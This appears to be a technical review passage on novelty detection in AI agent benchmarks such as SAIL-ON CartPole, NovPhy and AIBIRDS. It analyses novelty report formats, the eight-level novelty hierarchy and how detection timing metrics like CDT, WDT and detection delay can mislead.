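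Holder and colleagues report that in the last phase of SAIL-ON, agents had to characterize novelties in a language agreed on by the agent teams and the domain teams. Such a language makes the answers easier to check, but a designer who sees "friction" and "bounce" in its vocabulary knows that either might change and can build an agent that looks for those changes. PAL's free-text field doesn't reveal what might change, but its answers are harder to compare.

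CartPole agents also have to send these reports after training episodes, when nothing has changed. These reports could show evaluators how much suspicion of novelty an agent reports under normal conditions. But some may come from an agent that hasn't learned anything yet, because the steps in WSU's *Installing and Running Novelty Generator* allow developers to wait until the last training episode ends before training their model.

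### A changed world and an unfamiliar image

In the SAIL-ON image protocol, the agent receives images in small batches. It has to judge whether novelty has appeared and give class probabilities for every image, including one for "unknown". For an agent that knows three kinds of animal, part of a report might contain:

```
P_world_changed:    0.90
image 41:  unknown 0.75   cat 0.15   dog 0.05   horse 0.05
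image 42:  unknown 0.02   cat 0.95   dog 0.02   horse 0.01
```

The first line concerns the whole series, and the other two each concern a single picture. An agent can be almost certain that image 42 is a cat and still believe that the world has changed, because familiar animals can turn up after new ones have appeared. Conversely, an agent that meets one strange picture among hundreds of normal ones could give it a high probability of being unknown and still think it unlikely that the world has changed.

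None of the other three formats has separate fields for these two judgements. After one very odd game, an Angry Birds agent can only choose whether to raise its estimate that the novelty has begun. It cannot report that the game was odd but probably a fluke.

The probability that the world has changed counts as an alarm only once it reaches a threshold. DARPA SAIL-ON measures detection from the moment the agent declares a change, but neither the protocol nor the metrics specify that threshold.

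The "unknown" class lumps all unfamiliar things together. If zebras and camels both appear, the agent can learn to tell them apart internally, but it has to report both as unknown. A variant protocol, DARPA SAIL-ON's *Continuous Open-set Novelty Detection, Discovery, Adaptation (CONDDA)*, lets the agent add a new class for each group it discovers. It could then put the zebras in one cluster and the camels in another without having a name for either. The programme's software supports this variant, but DARPA did not use it in its evaluations.

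### When did the change begin?

None of the four formats has a field for the agent's estimate of when the change happened. A CartPole agent might need ten novel episodes before it is confident, and then realise from its records that the pole has been behaving differently since episode 31. It can raise its novelty estimate after episode 40, but it can't correct the low numbers it sent for episodes 31 to 39. In PAL, it could at best mention the earlier start in the free text.

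NovPhy comes closest to requiring an estimate of when the change began, since its agents name the task where they think the novelty appeared. That could mean either the task in which the change began or the one in which the agent noticed it. Gamage and colleagues calculate the detection delay by counting novel tasks up to the one in which the agent reports the change, so in practice they record when the agent noticed it. This is enough to compare agents in a benchmark, but someone supervising an agent outside the benchmark would need its estimate of when the change began to decide which of its earlier results to check.

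## What does a novelty level mean, and can an agent infer it?

A novelty level is a number for the kind of thing that has changed, such as an object, another agent or the environment as a whole. The numbers come from the novelty hierarchy, a classification that a working group of SAIL-ON researchers drew up and revised several times. An agent can often work out from its observations what has changed. To report the correct level, it also has to know how the evaluators classify that change, and they have not always classified changes consistently.

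### From three levels to eight

In the first phase of SAIL-ON, the CartPole tests used the same three levels as the AIBIRDS competition: class, attribute and representation. According to *CartPole Domain*, level 1 was a longer pole, level 2 was friction between the cart and its track, and level 3 was a loss of sensor precision. The names suggest that a class novelty is a new kind of thing, an attribute novelty is a new property of a familiar thing, and a representation novelty is a new way for the world to appear to the agent. Even in this phase, the tests only loosely matched the names, because a longer pole seems more like a new property than a new kind of thing.

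None of these levels covers the most ordinary kind of newness, where the agent meets another object of a type it already knows. SAIL-ON's researchers called this instance novelty. Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck (2023) explain in *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* that it does not count as a novelty at the object level.

The eight levels of the final hierarchy sort novelties by the part of the world that changes. The definitions still use the old terms. For example, level 1 covers new classes, attributes or representations of "non-volitional entities", meaning things without goals. In the table, the chess examples come from Holder and colleagues' overview of the field, and the CartPole examples come from the second and third phases of WSU's test.

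| Level | What changes | Chess example | CartPole example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Objects | Things without goals | The board has more columns | The pole is longer |
| 2. Agents | Other things with goals | The opponent uses a new opening strategy | Blocks move along a line, not at random |
| 3. Actions | How other agents behave | The opponent takes more time per move | Some blocks start off towards the cart |
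| 4. Relations | Static relationships between things | Rooks and bishops swap starting positions | Blocks bounce off the walls with more energy |
| 5. Interactions | How things affect one another | Capturing a piece costs the agent one of its own | Blocks attract the pole |
| 6. Environment | Conditions not tied to any one thing | All pieces move forward a square every three turns | A wind blows |
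| 7. Goals | What other agents aim for | A player must capture one piece of each type to win | A force pushes blocks towards the cart and pole |
| 8. Events | Changes that no agent brings about on purpose | Captured pieces return after a delay | Extra blocks keep appearing |

A level number means little without the version it belongs to. In CartPole, only level 1 kept its meaning between versions. Level 2 changed from track friction to blocks that move along a line, and level 3 changed from imprecise sensors to blocks that start out moving towards the cart. The Angry Birds testbed NovPhy swaps two of the final levels, so in Gamage and colleagues' numbering, interactions are level 4 and relations are level 5.

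The sixth type was called "rules" before it was renamed "environment" and redefined. Rules were global constraints that affect every entity, whereas an environment novelty only has to be independent of any specific entity. SAIL-ON's guidance for the environment level includes the example of a wind that blows in only part of the space, which would not clearly have counted as a rule. Both names were in use for years. Molineaux and colleagues reproduce a version from about January 2022 that already has "environments", but some later publications still have "rules". In *Characterizing Novelty in the DOD Domain*, one set of slides by Chadwick, Soultanian and colleagues (2022) lists the eighth type as "events" in one table and "environment" in the next.

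### Level and difficulty

A level 8 novelty is not necessarily more severe than a level 1 novelty. Molineaux and colleagues say the levels are still called a "hierarchy" only for historical reasons. Chadwick, Chao and colleagues (2023) likewise note in *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* that novelties do not become harder to detect, characterize or handle as the level rises.

Test designers set difficulty separately, through easy, medium and hard versions within each level. At level 3 in CartPole, the chance that a block starts off towards the cart is 25, 50 or 75 per cent. At level 8, a new block appears every three ticks, every two ticks or every tick. But the easy and hard versions sometimes differ in kind, not just in strength. In the first phase, track friction resisted the cart's motion in the easy version, while the hard version applied the same friction value in reverse,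 which in effect made each push stronger.

Chadwick and colleagues suggest drawing the values at random. In their scenario, a fighter jet has to destroy an ammunition store while avoiding missile launchers, and the novelty is a longer missile range. The range averages 50 km in the easy version, 55 km in the medium and 60 km in the hard, with standard deviations of 2, 2.5 and 3 km. These distributions overlap, so a missile with a range of 53 km could belong to either the easy or the medium version.

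It is less clear whether the hard versions are hard to detect or only hard to cope with. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023) applies the three grades to both detecting a novelty and coping with it. A later version of the same work, *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023), applies them only to coping.

The later definition fits the evidence better. In *Detecting and Reacting to Smart Home Novelties*, Holder, Eaves and colleagues (2025) built a test in which agents recognise people's activities from household sensors. They observe that harder novelties tend to be easier to detect because performance changes more. A CartPole agent described below shows the same pattern. It took about 15 episodes to detect the easy level 3 novelty and 4 to detect the hard one, although its average score was lower in the hard version (0.32, compared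 with 0.63).

The grades are also only the designers' expectations. Holder and colleagues concluded after SAIL-ON that difficulty depends heavily on the agent and that there is no clear way to measure it in advance.

### What the evaluator knows and what the agent sees

An agent can misjudge a novelty's level because it never sees the world directly. *Towards a Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2021) gives a formal account of this that separates the world, the observations and the agent.

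World space contains the possible states of the world, and each state includes facts that no sensor measures. In CartPole these include gravity, the mass of the cart, the length of the pole and the force of a push. A perceptual operator *P* turns a world state *w* into an observation *x* = *P*(*w*). In basic CartPole, *x* is four numbers that describe the position and motion of the cart and pole. The agent receives *x* but never *w*. Some of its internal states amount to a judgement that the world is novel.

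Novelty then depends on distance from past experience. A dissimilarity function *D* measures how much two states differ for the purposes of the task, and a threshold δ sets how large a difference counts. If *E* is the set of world states that the agent has encountered so far, a new state *w′* is a world novelty when

$$\min_{w \in E} D_{\text{world}}(w, w') > \delta_{\text{world}}$$

A state is novel when even the most similar past state differs from it by more than a threshold. An observation novelty meets the same kind of condition, with a dissimilarity function and threshold for observations. An agent novelty is whatever the agent itself judges to be novel.

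Whether a change counts as an observation novelty depends on the dissimilarity function. Comparing single readings would miss a longer pole, because a long pole can lean at the same angle as a short one. For CartPole, Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues instead start both worlds from the same observed state, apply the same push, and measure how far apart the next readings are. A longer pole can therefore be an observation novelty even though no sensor measures length.

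The three judgements can differ. Suppose a second cart and pole stood nearby, invisible to the agent and with no effect on the first. A change to the second pole would be a world novelty but not an observation novelty. The framework calls this an imperceptible novelty. Conversely, a transmission glitch can produce a faux novelty, a strange observation in an unchanged world. An agent can also ignore a novelty that its observations reveal.

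Only an oracle, someone with access to the true world states, can determine whether the world is novel. In a benchmark, the evaluators are the oracle because they introduced the change. They also assign the novelty level, which classifies the change in the world, not its effect on the observations. The agent has to infer the level from those effects alone.

Evaluators could instead define novelty relative to the agent. *NovelGym* gives the example of a flipped floor plan, which is novel to an agent that assumes a particular layout but may not be to one that steers by LiDAR (laser distance sensing). Molineaux and colleagues prefer to define novelty relative to the world, because otherwise two agents with different histories could not face the same novelty. That is a good reason, but the agent may then be unable to infer the correct label.

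### When the evidence does not settle the level

Two of WSU's sample novelties for CartPole have different levels, but their hints consist of the same three terms: "block", "direction" and "toward location". In the level 3 (actions) novelty, the blocks initially move towards a random point, while in the level 7 (goals) novelty, the centre of the floor attracts them. An agent could therefore fill in every descriptive field of its report correctly and still be unable to derive the level from the description. If the two levels were equally common, it could do no better from the description alone than give each a probability of 0.5.

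The sensors provide more information than the description, including the position and velocity of every block throughout the episode. A block that gets a single push at the start should keep roughly the same course until it hits something, while the path of a block under constant attraction should keep bending towards the centre. With enough undisturbed flight paths, an agent could distinguish the two cases. But it would also have to know that WSU treats the initial push as an action and the lasting pull as a goal, which it can't learn from the blocks' motion.

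NovPhy has a similar pair. Its Angry Birds levels contain Air Turbulence, a patch of air that pushes objects upwards and that Gamage and colleagues treat as an agent with a goal. Making it push upwards harder is a level 3 novelty, while making it push downwards is level 7. The player sees objects accelerate unusually in both cases, and the levels differ only because of the direction of the force.

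Sometimes the observations themselves are ambiguous. In CartPole, a longer pole is a level 1 novelty, and a change in gravity belongs at level 6. A longer pole tips more slowly, but so does a normal pole in weaker gravity. For a uniform pole moving in one plane, the angular acceleration is

$$\ddot{\theta} = \frac{3}{4\ell}\,(g\sin\theta - a\cos\theta)$$

where θ is the pole's lean from the vertical, ℓ is half its length, *g* is gravity and *a* is the acceleration of the cart. While the cart moves at a steady speed, *a* is zero and only the ratio *g*/ℓ matters. Doubling the length then has exactly the same effect as halving gravity, so an agent that only watched the pole fall could not tell level 1 from level 6. When the cart accelerates, the second term comes into play, and it depends on length but not on gravity. The longer pole responds half as strongly to the same acceleration, while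 the normal pole in weak gravity responds as it always did. To name the level, the agent may therefore have to push the cart to gain information, even when the push doesn't help it balance the pole.

### Evaluators who disagree about the label

Evaluators know exactly what they changed, but they can still disagree about its level, as they do with sensor faults. In Chadwick and colleagues' military scenario, a sensor that stops transmitting is a relation novelty, and one that transmits false data is an interaction novelty. In the smart-home test, switching off the sensors in one room is a relation novelty, but switching on extra sensors is an object novelty. Holder, Eaves and colleagues acknowledge that they could also have used disabled sensors for the object level. In the first phase of CartPole, imprecise sensors were a representation novelty.

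Blocks are another example. WSU's samples put slower blocks at level 2, which treats the blocks as agents. Molineaux and colleagues give faster blocks as an example of level 1 novelty, which treats them as objects. SAIL-ON accepted such disagreement in its guidance to test designers: "Researchers will disagree on what 'goal-oriented behavior' means. This is fine". Chadwick and colleagues similarly say that some novelties fit more than one level, and that they chose the best fit. They put missile launchers that become mobile at the actions level, but launchers that become mobile and approach the jet at the interactions level.

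Molineaux and colleagues tried to remove the ambiguity with formal tests. They describe the environment in a logical language and list the edits that turn the normal version into the novel one. A separate test for each level checks whether those edits qualify. For example, an object novelty must add a type of object, add a property of objects or change a property's initial distribution. The affected property must also matter to how the environment works.

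These tests have definite results, but the results don't always match the levels that test designers assigned. WSU's level 7 sample, a pull towards the centre of the floor, would probably fail the level 7 test, because a goal novelty has to change how performance is calculated and the pull doesn't appear to do that. The tests can also overlap, although the working group intended the levels to be mutually exclusive. If an edit made a rival's action also change which agent controls a cart, it would seem to pass the tests for both actions and interactions. The language can't express changes in what the agent can observe, so the tests can't determine the level of a broken sensor.

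The level can also depend on how someone chose to describe the environment. Molineaux and colleagues report that such choices have moved novelties from one level to another. They add that an agent that has learned its own description may classify a change differently from a human, even if both descriptions fit the same observations.

### How accurately do agents classify novelties?

The evidence is limited. The most direct test is in *Weibull-Open-World (WOW) Multi-Type Novelty Detection in CartPole3D* (Boult, Windesheim and colleagues, 2022), where an agent balanced a pole in a three-dimensional version of CartPole while balls flew around it. One team built the agent, and a team at another university designed the novelties and kept them secret. The novelties came from four levels (agents, actions, relations and interactions), each with three difficulties, and there were 30 runs for every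 combination.

The agent tracked 64 quantities and used a statistical model of extreme values to judge which were abnormal. It grouped the quantities by the kind of novelty they might indicate. It treated unusual starting positions as possible signs of a changed agent, unusual speeds as possible signs of a changed action, and most of the remaining quantities, including errors in its predictions, as possible signs of a changed relation. When it reported a change, it also produced a line of text listing the deviations, such as the number of abnormal ball speeds. Human graders compared the text with the true novelty and scored whether it identified the right object and the right property.

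| Level of the novelty | Correctly detected | Right object | Right property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Actions | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Relations | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Interactions | 1% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros are mostly due to missed detections. The agent described a novelty only after reporting one, and it hardly ever reported the relation and interaction novelties, which barely affected how well it balanced the pole. The results therefore don't show how well it would have described these novelties if it had detected them. It did detect 10 per cent of the hard relation novelties and still scored zero for describing them, but that is a small sample.

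The perfect scores are also weaker evidence that the agent can infer levels, because the graders scored the object and the property, not the level. If the agent novelties and the action novelties both changed how the balls moved, as they do in WSU's published settings, then "balls" and "movement" would be correct for both and would not distinguish level 2 from level 3. The agent also did not try to state the type of change, such as an increase in speed, and scored zero on that part.

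Some of the failures may come from the names of the levels, because the agent's designers knew the names but had to guess what the evaluators would put under them. They expected "relations" to cover spatial position, the tilt of the floor, friction and the like. They took "interactions" to mean contact between the balls and the cart, so they relied on collisions to reveal them. After the test, they suspected that interactions were between one ball and another, which their agent could not detect because it pooled the data from all the balls.

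By the end of SAIL-ON, each agent had to handle and characterize all eight types of novelty, in three domains and a separate military one. But Holder and colleagues' overview doesn't report how often the agents named the right level, and none of the programme's measures covers this.

### Are levels worth reporting?

Levels are most useful to the people who design tests. Gamage and colleagues argue that the hierarchy helps designers cover a wide range of changes and find the kinds an agent can't handle. It also exposes gaps in existing benchmarks. By their count, the Monopoly simulator covers the first three levels, NovGrid the first two, and NovelCraft, a benchmark based on Minecraft, only the first. A good result in NovelCraft is therefore little evidence that an agent can deal with changed goals or events.

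Separate results for each level can also show a weakness that an average would hide. The CartPole agent detected every novelty at two levels and almost none at the other two, but its average over the four levels, about 51 per cent, suggests a mediocre detector.

A shared vocabulary also helps researchers compare domains as different as chess and smart homes, but only roughly, because one level can contain very different changes. NovPhy has a single novelty for each level, which it applies to five physical situations such as rolling and sliding. Its environment novelty is reversed gravity, so an agent that fails at this level might still cope well with wind.

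The case for asking agents to infer the level is weaker. A supervisor who reads "level 6" learns less than one who reads "gravity is weaker". The level also doesn't determine the right response. Wind and weaker gravity are both level 6 novelties but need different corrections. Dodging is the right response both to blocks that start off moving towards the cart (level 3) and to blocks that a force drives towards it (level 7). This may be one reason why characterization did little to help SAIL-ON's agents adapt. Goel and colleagues point out that an agent may classify a novelty only implicitly, and that this can be enough to trigger a useful action. Such an agent would gain little from inferring the level.

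It would probably be better if agents described the change and evaluators assigned the level afterwards. The descriptions would have to be richer than WSU's, which don't distinguish a single push from a lasting pull. If evaluators still want agents to report levels, they should provide labelled examples of each, because the boundaries are conventions that an agent can't discover by playing. Such examples would reveal something about the hidden novelties, but SAIL-ON already accepted that risk when it released its samples.

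## How is the timing of a detection scored?

An alarm is most useful if it comes soon after the change, and never before it. Evaluators check whether an agent's first alarm falls after the change point and count how many novel instances passed before that alarm. For this score, a reported probability matters only in whether it crosses the detection threshold and so raises an alarm. Tests in which the change is present from the start, like the one Singh and colleagues built for language-model agents, have no change point to measure from, so evaluators compare success rates instead.

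### Three measures

A trial that contains a change can end in three ways. The agent raises an alarm too early, raises its first alarm after the change, or never raises one. Pinto and colleagues define the measures that most of this field uses. For trial *t*, let FP be the number of normal instances that the agent flags as novel, and TP the number of novel instances that it flags. With |*T*| trials in total:

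$$\text{CDT} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t} \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } FP_t = 0 \text{ and } TP_t > 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$$\text{WDT} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t} \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } FP_t > 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$$\text{IDN} = \frac{1}{N_{\text{CDT}}}\sum_{t \,\text{correct}} n_t$$

CDT is the share of correctly detected trials, and WDT ("wrongly detected trials") is the share with at least one false alarm. IDN ("instances to detect novelty") is the mean detection delay over the *N* correctly detected trials, where the delay *n* is the number of novel instances that the agent misses before its first alarm. The share of trials in which the agent never raises an alarm is 1 − CDT − WDT.

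SAIL-ON used the same three quantities under other names.

| Quantity | Pinto and colleagues | Holder and colleagues | DARPA SAIL-ON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of correctly detected trials | CDT | CDT | M2 |
| Share of trials with a false alarm | WDT | FP | M2.1 |
| Mean delay in correctly detected trials | IDN | FN-CDT | M1 |

False negatives (FN) are novel instances that the agent fails to flag. The Monopoly paper *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* calls the first quantity "Novelty Detection Accuracy", although it is not accuracy in the usual statistical sense.

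M1 and IDN define delay slightly differently. The formula that DARPA SAIL-ON gives for M1 counts every novel instance that the agent fails to flag, including those after its first alarm, while IDN counts only those before the first alarm. The two are equal if the agent keeps its alarm on until the end of the trial. If the agent raises an alarm in the third of ten novel games and withdraws it in the fourth, IDN is 2 but M1 is 9.

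Papers also differ in whether they count the game in which the agent detects the change. Xue and colleagues counted it in the AIBIRDS competition, as Gamage and colleagues did in NovPhy, so the best possible delay is 1 on their scale, compared with 0 on the scale of Pinto and colleagues.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent plays three trials of 20 games, and the novelty begins in game 11 of each. The agent first raises an alarm in game 13 of trial A and game 9 of trial B, and keeps it on for the rest of the trial. It never raises an alarm in trial C.

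Only trial A is correctly detected, so CDT is 1/3. Trial B has a false alarm, so WDT is also 1/3. In trial A the agent missed games 11 and 12, so the mean delay is 2 missed games, or 3 by the AIBIRDS count. Trials B and C don't affect the delay.

Standard classifier measures treat each of the 20 games in a trial as a separate case to be labeled "normal" or "novel". Accuracy is the share of games that the agent labels correctly. Recall is the share of novel games that it flags as novel, and precision is the share of flagged games that are novel. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of normal games that the agent leaves unflagged.

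| Trial | First alarm | Outcome | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Game 13 | Correct, 2 games missed | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| B | Game 9 | False alarm | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| C | Never | Missed | 0.50 | 0.50 | Undefined | 0.00 |

Accuracy and balanced accuracy are the same for A and B, because each contains two wrongly labelled games. But in trial A the agent detected the change two games late, and in trial B it announced a change that had not happened. Recall is even higher for B. Precision is higher for A, but it is undefined for trial C, where the agent flagged nothing.

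### Why classification measures mislead

The games in a trial come in a fixed order, with the novelty introduced at one point, and an agent that has raised an alarm usually keeps it on. A false alarm before that point therefore produces a long run of correct labels once the novelty arrives.

Accuracy also depends on the mix of normal and novel games. Pinto and colleagues used trials with 10 to 20 normal games followed by 100 novel ones. An agent that reported novelty in every game would have an accuracy between 0.83 and 0.91, and one that never reported it would have an accuracy between 0.09 and 0.17. Both would have a CDT of zero. Balanced accuracy removes the effect of the mix, but it gives both agents 0.5 even though neither has detected anything.

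None of these measures records when the agent detected the change. If an agent flags eight of the ten novel games in a trial, its recall is 0.8 whether it missed the first two games or the last two. The difference matters a lot to someone waiting for a warning, because missing the first two delays the warning until the third game.

Pinto and colleagues also considered the activity monitoring operating characteristic, a curve used in disease surveillance and similar monitoring. It shows how much faster a detector becomes as its operators accept more false alarms. They set it aside because it uses the rate of false alarms, while they care only about whether a trial contains any. But evaluators could draw the same kind of curve with WDT in place of the false alarm rate. DARPA SAIL-ON's *Source code for sail_on_client.evaluate.metrics* already does part of this by calculating the delay at nine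 detection thresholds between 0.175 and 0.9, so evaluators can see how much later an agent's alarms would come if it were more cautious about raising them.

The same software still calculates accuracy, precision, recall and a score that combines the last two. It sets precision to zero when the agent flags nothing, which avoids undefined values.

### Two agents and eighteen novelties

Pinto and colleagues compared the measures on real results by running two Angry Birds agents, A and B, on 18 novelties with 50 trials each. They report ten of the 36 agent-novelty combinations, chosen to illustrate particular points. Six of those ten are enough to show the pattern.

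| Agent and novelty | Accuracy | Recall | CDT | WDT | Mean delay (IDN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, novelty 1 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 | None |
| B, novelty 8 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.00 | 52.89 |
| A, novelty 18 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 31.59 |
| B, novelty 7 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.74 | 0.02 | 39.19 |
| A, novelty 15 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 8.83 |
| B, novelty 15 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 8.32 |

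The two middle rows have the same accuracy (0.35) and recall, but Agent B correctly detected 74 per cent of its trials and Agent A only 44 per cent. In the last two rows, both agents have an accuracy of 0.93, but Agent A raised a false alarm in 16 per cent of trials and Agent B in none. Agent A's precision was still 0.99. If an agent raises a false alarm in the tenth of 15 normal games and keeps it on, it flags six normal games and 100 novel ones, so its precision for that trial is still 0.94.

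In the first row, agent A never correctly detected novelty 1, yet its recall is 0.10, exactly the share of trials with a false alarm. It probably raised an early alarm in five of the 50 trials and kept it on, so it flagged all the novel games in those five and none in the others. If so, all of its recall comes from trials with a false alarm.

Agent B's result on novelty 8 looks worse than this on every classification measure that has a value, except balanced accuracy, which is the same. Pinto and colleagues use it to show that standard measures can hide a real success, since the agent detected the change correctly in 54 per cent of trials with no false alarms. Their point is fair, but the low recall also contains information that CDT leaves out. If the agent had kept its alarms on, it would have flagged about 47 of the 100 novel games in each correct trial, and its overall recall would have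 been 0.25. The reported recall of 0.04 means it flagged only about seven games in each correct trial, so it must have withdrawn most of its alarms soon after raising them.

The same calculation helps explain the two middle rows. Pinto and colleagues attribute the identical scores to the numbers of normal and novel games, but recall does not depend on the number of normal games. If its alarms had lasted, Agent B's recall on novelty 7 would have been at least 0.45. It seems to have detected the change more often than Agent A but also withdrawn its alarms more often. Agent B would therefore be the better detector for someone who acts on the first alarm, but someone who checks the agent's current estimate from time to time would often find no alarm.

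CDT therefore needs a second measure for agents that turn the alarm off after raising it. Pinto and colleagues suggest a stricter version that would work because it requires the alarm to stay on, but they do not report it for this experiment.

### The AIBIRDS detection score

Scoring correctness and speed separately doesn't always produce a ranking, because one agent may detect more changes while another detects them faster. Pinto and colleagues generally prefer the agent with more correct trials, arguing that it has more potential to improve by becoming faster. But the faster agent could also improve by detecting more changes.

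The organisers of AIBIRDS needed a single winner for their detection award, so Xue and colleagues combined the two numbers:

$$\text{detection score} = \text{CDT} \times (D_{\max} - \bar{D})$$

Here *D̄* is the mean delay in correctly detected trials, counting the game in which the agent detects the novelty, and *D*max is the delay if the agent detects it only in the last game. Every trial with a novelty had 40 novel games, so *D*max was 40 and the best possible score was 39.

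OpenMIND detected 68 per cent of trials correctly with a mean delay of 1.49 games, and HYDRA detected 83 per cent with a mean delay of 9.86:

$$0.68 \times (40 - 1.49) \approx 26.2 \qquad\qquad 0.83 \times (40 - 9.86) \approx 25.0$$

OpenMIND won although it was correct less often than HYDRA. The published scores, 26.32 and 25.12, are averages of each agent's scores for the three novelty levels. HYDRA would have had to detect the changes about 1.4 games sooner to match OpenMIND's score if HYDRA's share of correct trials had stayed the same.

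The formula has a simple meaning. Multiplying it out gives

$$\text{detection score} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \,\text{correct}} (D_{\max} - D_t)$$

which is the average number of novel games that remain after the detecting game, with zero for every trial that the agent misses or spoils with a false alarm. That is a sensible quantity if the purpose of an alarm is to let someone use the remaining games better.

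It also makes the ranking depend on the length of the trials. If each trial had included 100 novel games and the two agents had kept the same CDT and delay, OpenMIND would have scored about 67 and HYDRA about 75. HYDRA overtakes OpenMIND at about 48 novel games. An eight-game delay is a smaller share of a 100-game trial than of a 40-game one, so the organisers' choice of length also determined how much speed counted relative to correctness. Nothing in the account by Xue and colleagues suggests that the organisers chose the length for this reason.

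A single score can also obscure how an agent earned it. OpenMIND scored the maximum for representation novelties but only 19.50 for class novelties, exactly half the maximum. Detecting one of the two class novelties in the first game of every trial and never correctly detecting the other would produce this score, but so could other combinations. HYDRA's scores were more even, between 21.45 and 27.05 at all three levels. An evaluator who cares about unforeseen changes might therefore prefer HYDRA.

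The formula gives a miss and a false alarm the same score, zero, but their effects could be very different in use. A false alarm may interrupt an agent that is working well, while a miss lets a failing agent continue.

### Delay in the trials that an agent gets right

Mean delay covers only correctly detected trials, so detecting few changes can make an agent look fast. In NovPhy, for example, Gamage and colleagues found that Pig Shooter had the lowest share of correct trials of any agent, about 15 per cent, and the shortest delay, about five tasks. Datalab, a planning agent with several strategies, detected the change correctly in about 45 per cent of trials, with a delay of about eight tasks.

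The results for reversed gravity are the most extreme. Pig Shooter's average delay was 2.5 tasks, compared with 4.75 for Datalab. But Pig Shooter was correct in only 1 per cent of trials, about two out of 200, while Datalab was correct in 44 per cent. Comparing the two delays therefore gives almost no information about which agent notices reversed gravity sooner.

For the same reason, an agent can improve and still have a worse mean delay. Suppose it correctly detects 10 of 20 changes, missing one game each time. A better version detects those 10 just as fast and the other 10 after missing 15 games each. Its CDT rises from 50 to 100 per cent, but its mean delay rises from 1 game to 8.

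Delay would be even harder to interpret if it were not restricted to correct trials. SAIL-ON's software has a function that returns the number of novel samples an agent needed for its first alarm. As written, it returns 1 both when the agent raises an alarm on the first novel sample and when it never raises one, because it finds the position of the largest value in a list of yes-or-no answers and returns the first position when every answer is "no". It also ignores any alarm before the change. Its output is therefore meaningful only for trials that the evaluators already know were correctly detected.

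The AIBIRDS score largely avoids the selection problem, because a missed change counts the same as one detected in the last game. In the example of the improving agent, the better version would get the higher score. Another solution would be to plot the share of all trials in which an agent has correctly detected the change by the first novel game, the second, the third and so on. A fast agent that detects few changes would have a curve that rises early and then levels off at a low share. Readers could see both speed and detection rate without accepting the organisers' weighting of the two.

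### When should the clock start?

All of these measures count from the first novel instance, but the agent may not be able to observe the change yet. In NovPhy, an updraught looks the same when its force increases, so a player has to send something through it to find out. Human players took slightly longer to detect such changes, with an average delay of 1.19 tasks for the stronger updraught compared with 1.03 for a new colour.

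*Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023), which studies agents that learn to predict their environment, starts timing later, at the earliest time step at which the novelty is observable. It measures the difference between that step and the step at which the agent detects the novelty, and averages this "delay error" over all novel episodes. This avoids penalizing an agent for the time before it had any evidence. But evaluators have to work out when the evidence first appeared, which may depend on what the agent did. Timing would never start for an agent that never goes near the patch of air, so this measure is of little use for evaluating agents that avoid exploring.

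Time steps are also a finer unit than games. When delay is counted in games, an Angry Birds agent that recognises a new object before its first shot gets the same delay as one that recognises it after its last shot, if both report it during that game. In a test where each game is long or expensive, that difference could matter more than the difference between a delay of two games and a delay of three.

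### How the length of a trial affects the scores

Pinto and colleagues say that their measures do not depend on the number of normal or novel instances. The formulas do count each trial once regardless of its length, but a given agent's expected results still depend on the number of normal games, because each one is another chance for a false alarm, and one false alarm is enough to spoil the trial.

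Goel and colleagues measured false alarms in 2 per cent of normal games for one of their Polycraft agents. If false alarms are independent, an agent with that rate has an 82 per cent chance of getting through 10 normal games without one, a 67 per cent chance for 20 games and a 45 per cent chance for 40. These figures are upper limits on its CDT, however good it is at detecting real changes.

Trials had 0 to 10 normal games in AIBIRDS, 10 to 20 in the work of Pinto and colleagues, and 1 to 40 for agents in NovPhy. A CDT of 70 per cent would be a much better result in NovPhy than in AIBIRDS, even if the novelties were equally hard to detect.

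This also complicates the comparison between people and agents in NovPhy. The human players detected novelty correctly in 96 per cent of trials, with an average delay of 1.07 tasks. But their trials contained only one to four normal tasks and four novel ones, so they had few opportunities to raise a false alarm and their delay could not have exceeded 4. The agents had 40 novel tasks in each trial, so a single late detection could add 40 to their total. The published figures therefore exaggerate the difference, though people were probably still far better, since they nearly always noticed the change in the first novel task.

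A long series of novel games has the opposite effect, because it gives an agent more chances to raise an alarm after the change. For example, an agent could ignore the game and raise an alarm at random in 2 per cent of games. In trials with 10 to 20 normal games followed by 100 novel ones, it would get through the normal games without an alarm about 74 per cent of the time, and would then have an 87 per cent chance of raising one during the novel games. Its CDT would be about 64 per cent, with a mean delay of 34 missed games.

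Agent B's CDT for novelty 1, the neutral change, was 60 per cent with a delay of 44, which is no better than the random agent's result. Agent B differs in having a WDT of zero, whereas the random agent would raise a false alarm in 26 per cent of trials. Pinto and colleagues present WDT as an additional measure for evaluators who need it. Judging by these results, it should always accompany CDT, as it does in SAIL-ON's list.

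NovPhy's Random Agent is a real agent of roughly this kind. It shoots in random directions, and a simple detector monitors its pass rate. According to Gamage and colleagues, its random actions lead to detections at random positions in the trial. It correctly detected novelty in about 28 per cent of trials, nearly twice Pig Shooter's share.

### Constant alarms and late alarms

An agent can also earn credit by always raising its alarm at the same point. The simplest such strategy is to report novelty from the first game of every trial. It fails whenever a trial begins with a normal game, so it would have earned a CDT of zero in the experiment by Pinto and colleagues. But an AIBIRDS trial could begin with a novel game. If every number of normal games from 0 to 10 were equally likely, this would happen in one trial out of 11, and the strategy would earn a CDT of about 9 per cent, a delay of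 1 and a detection score of about 3.5.

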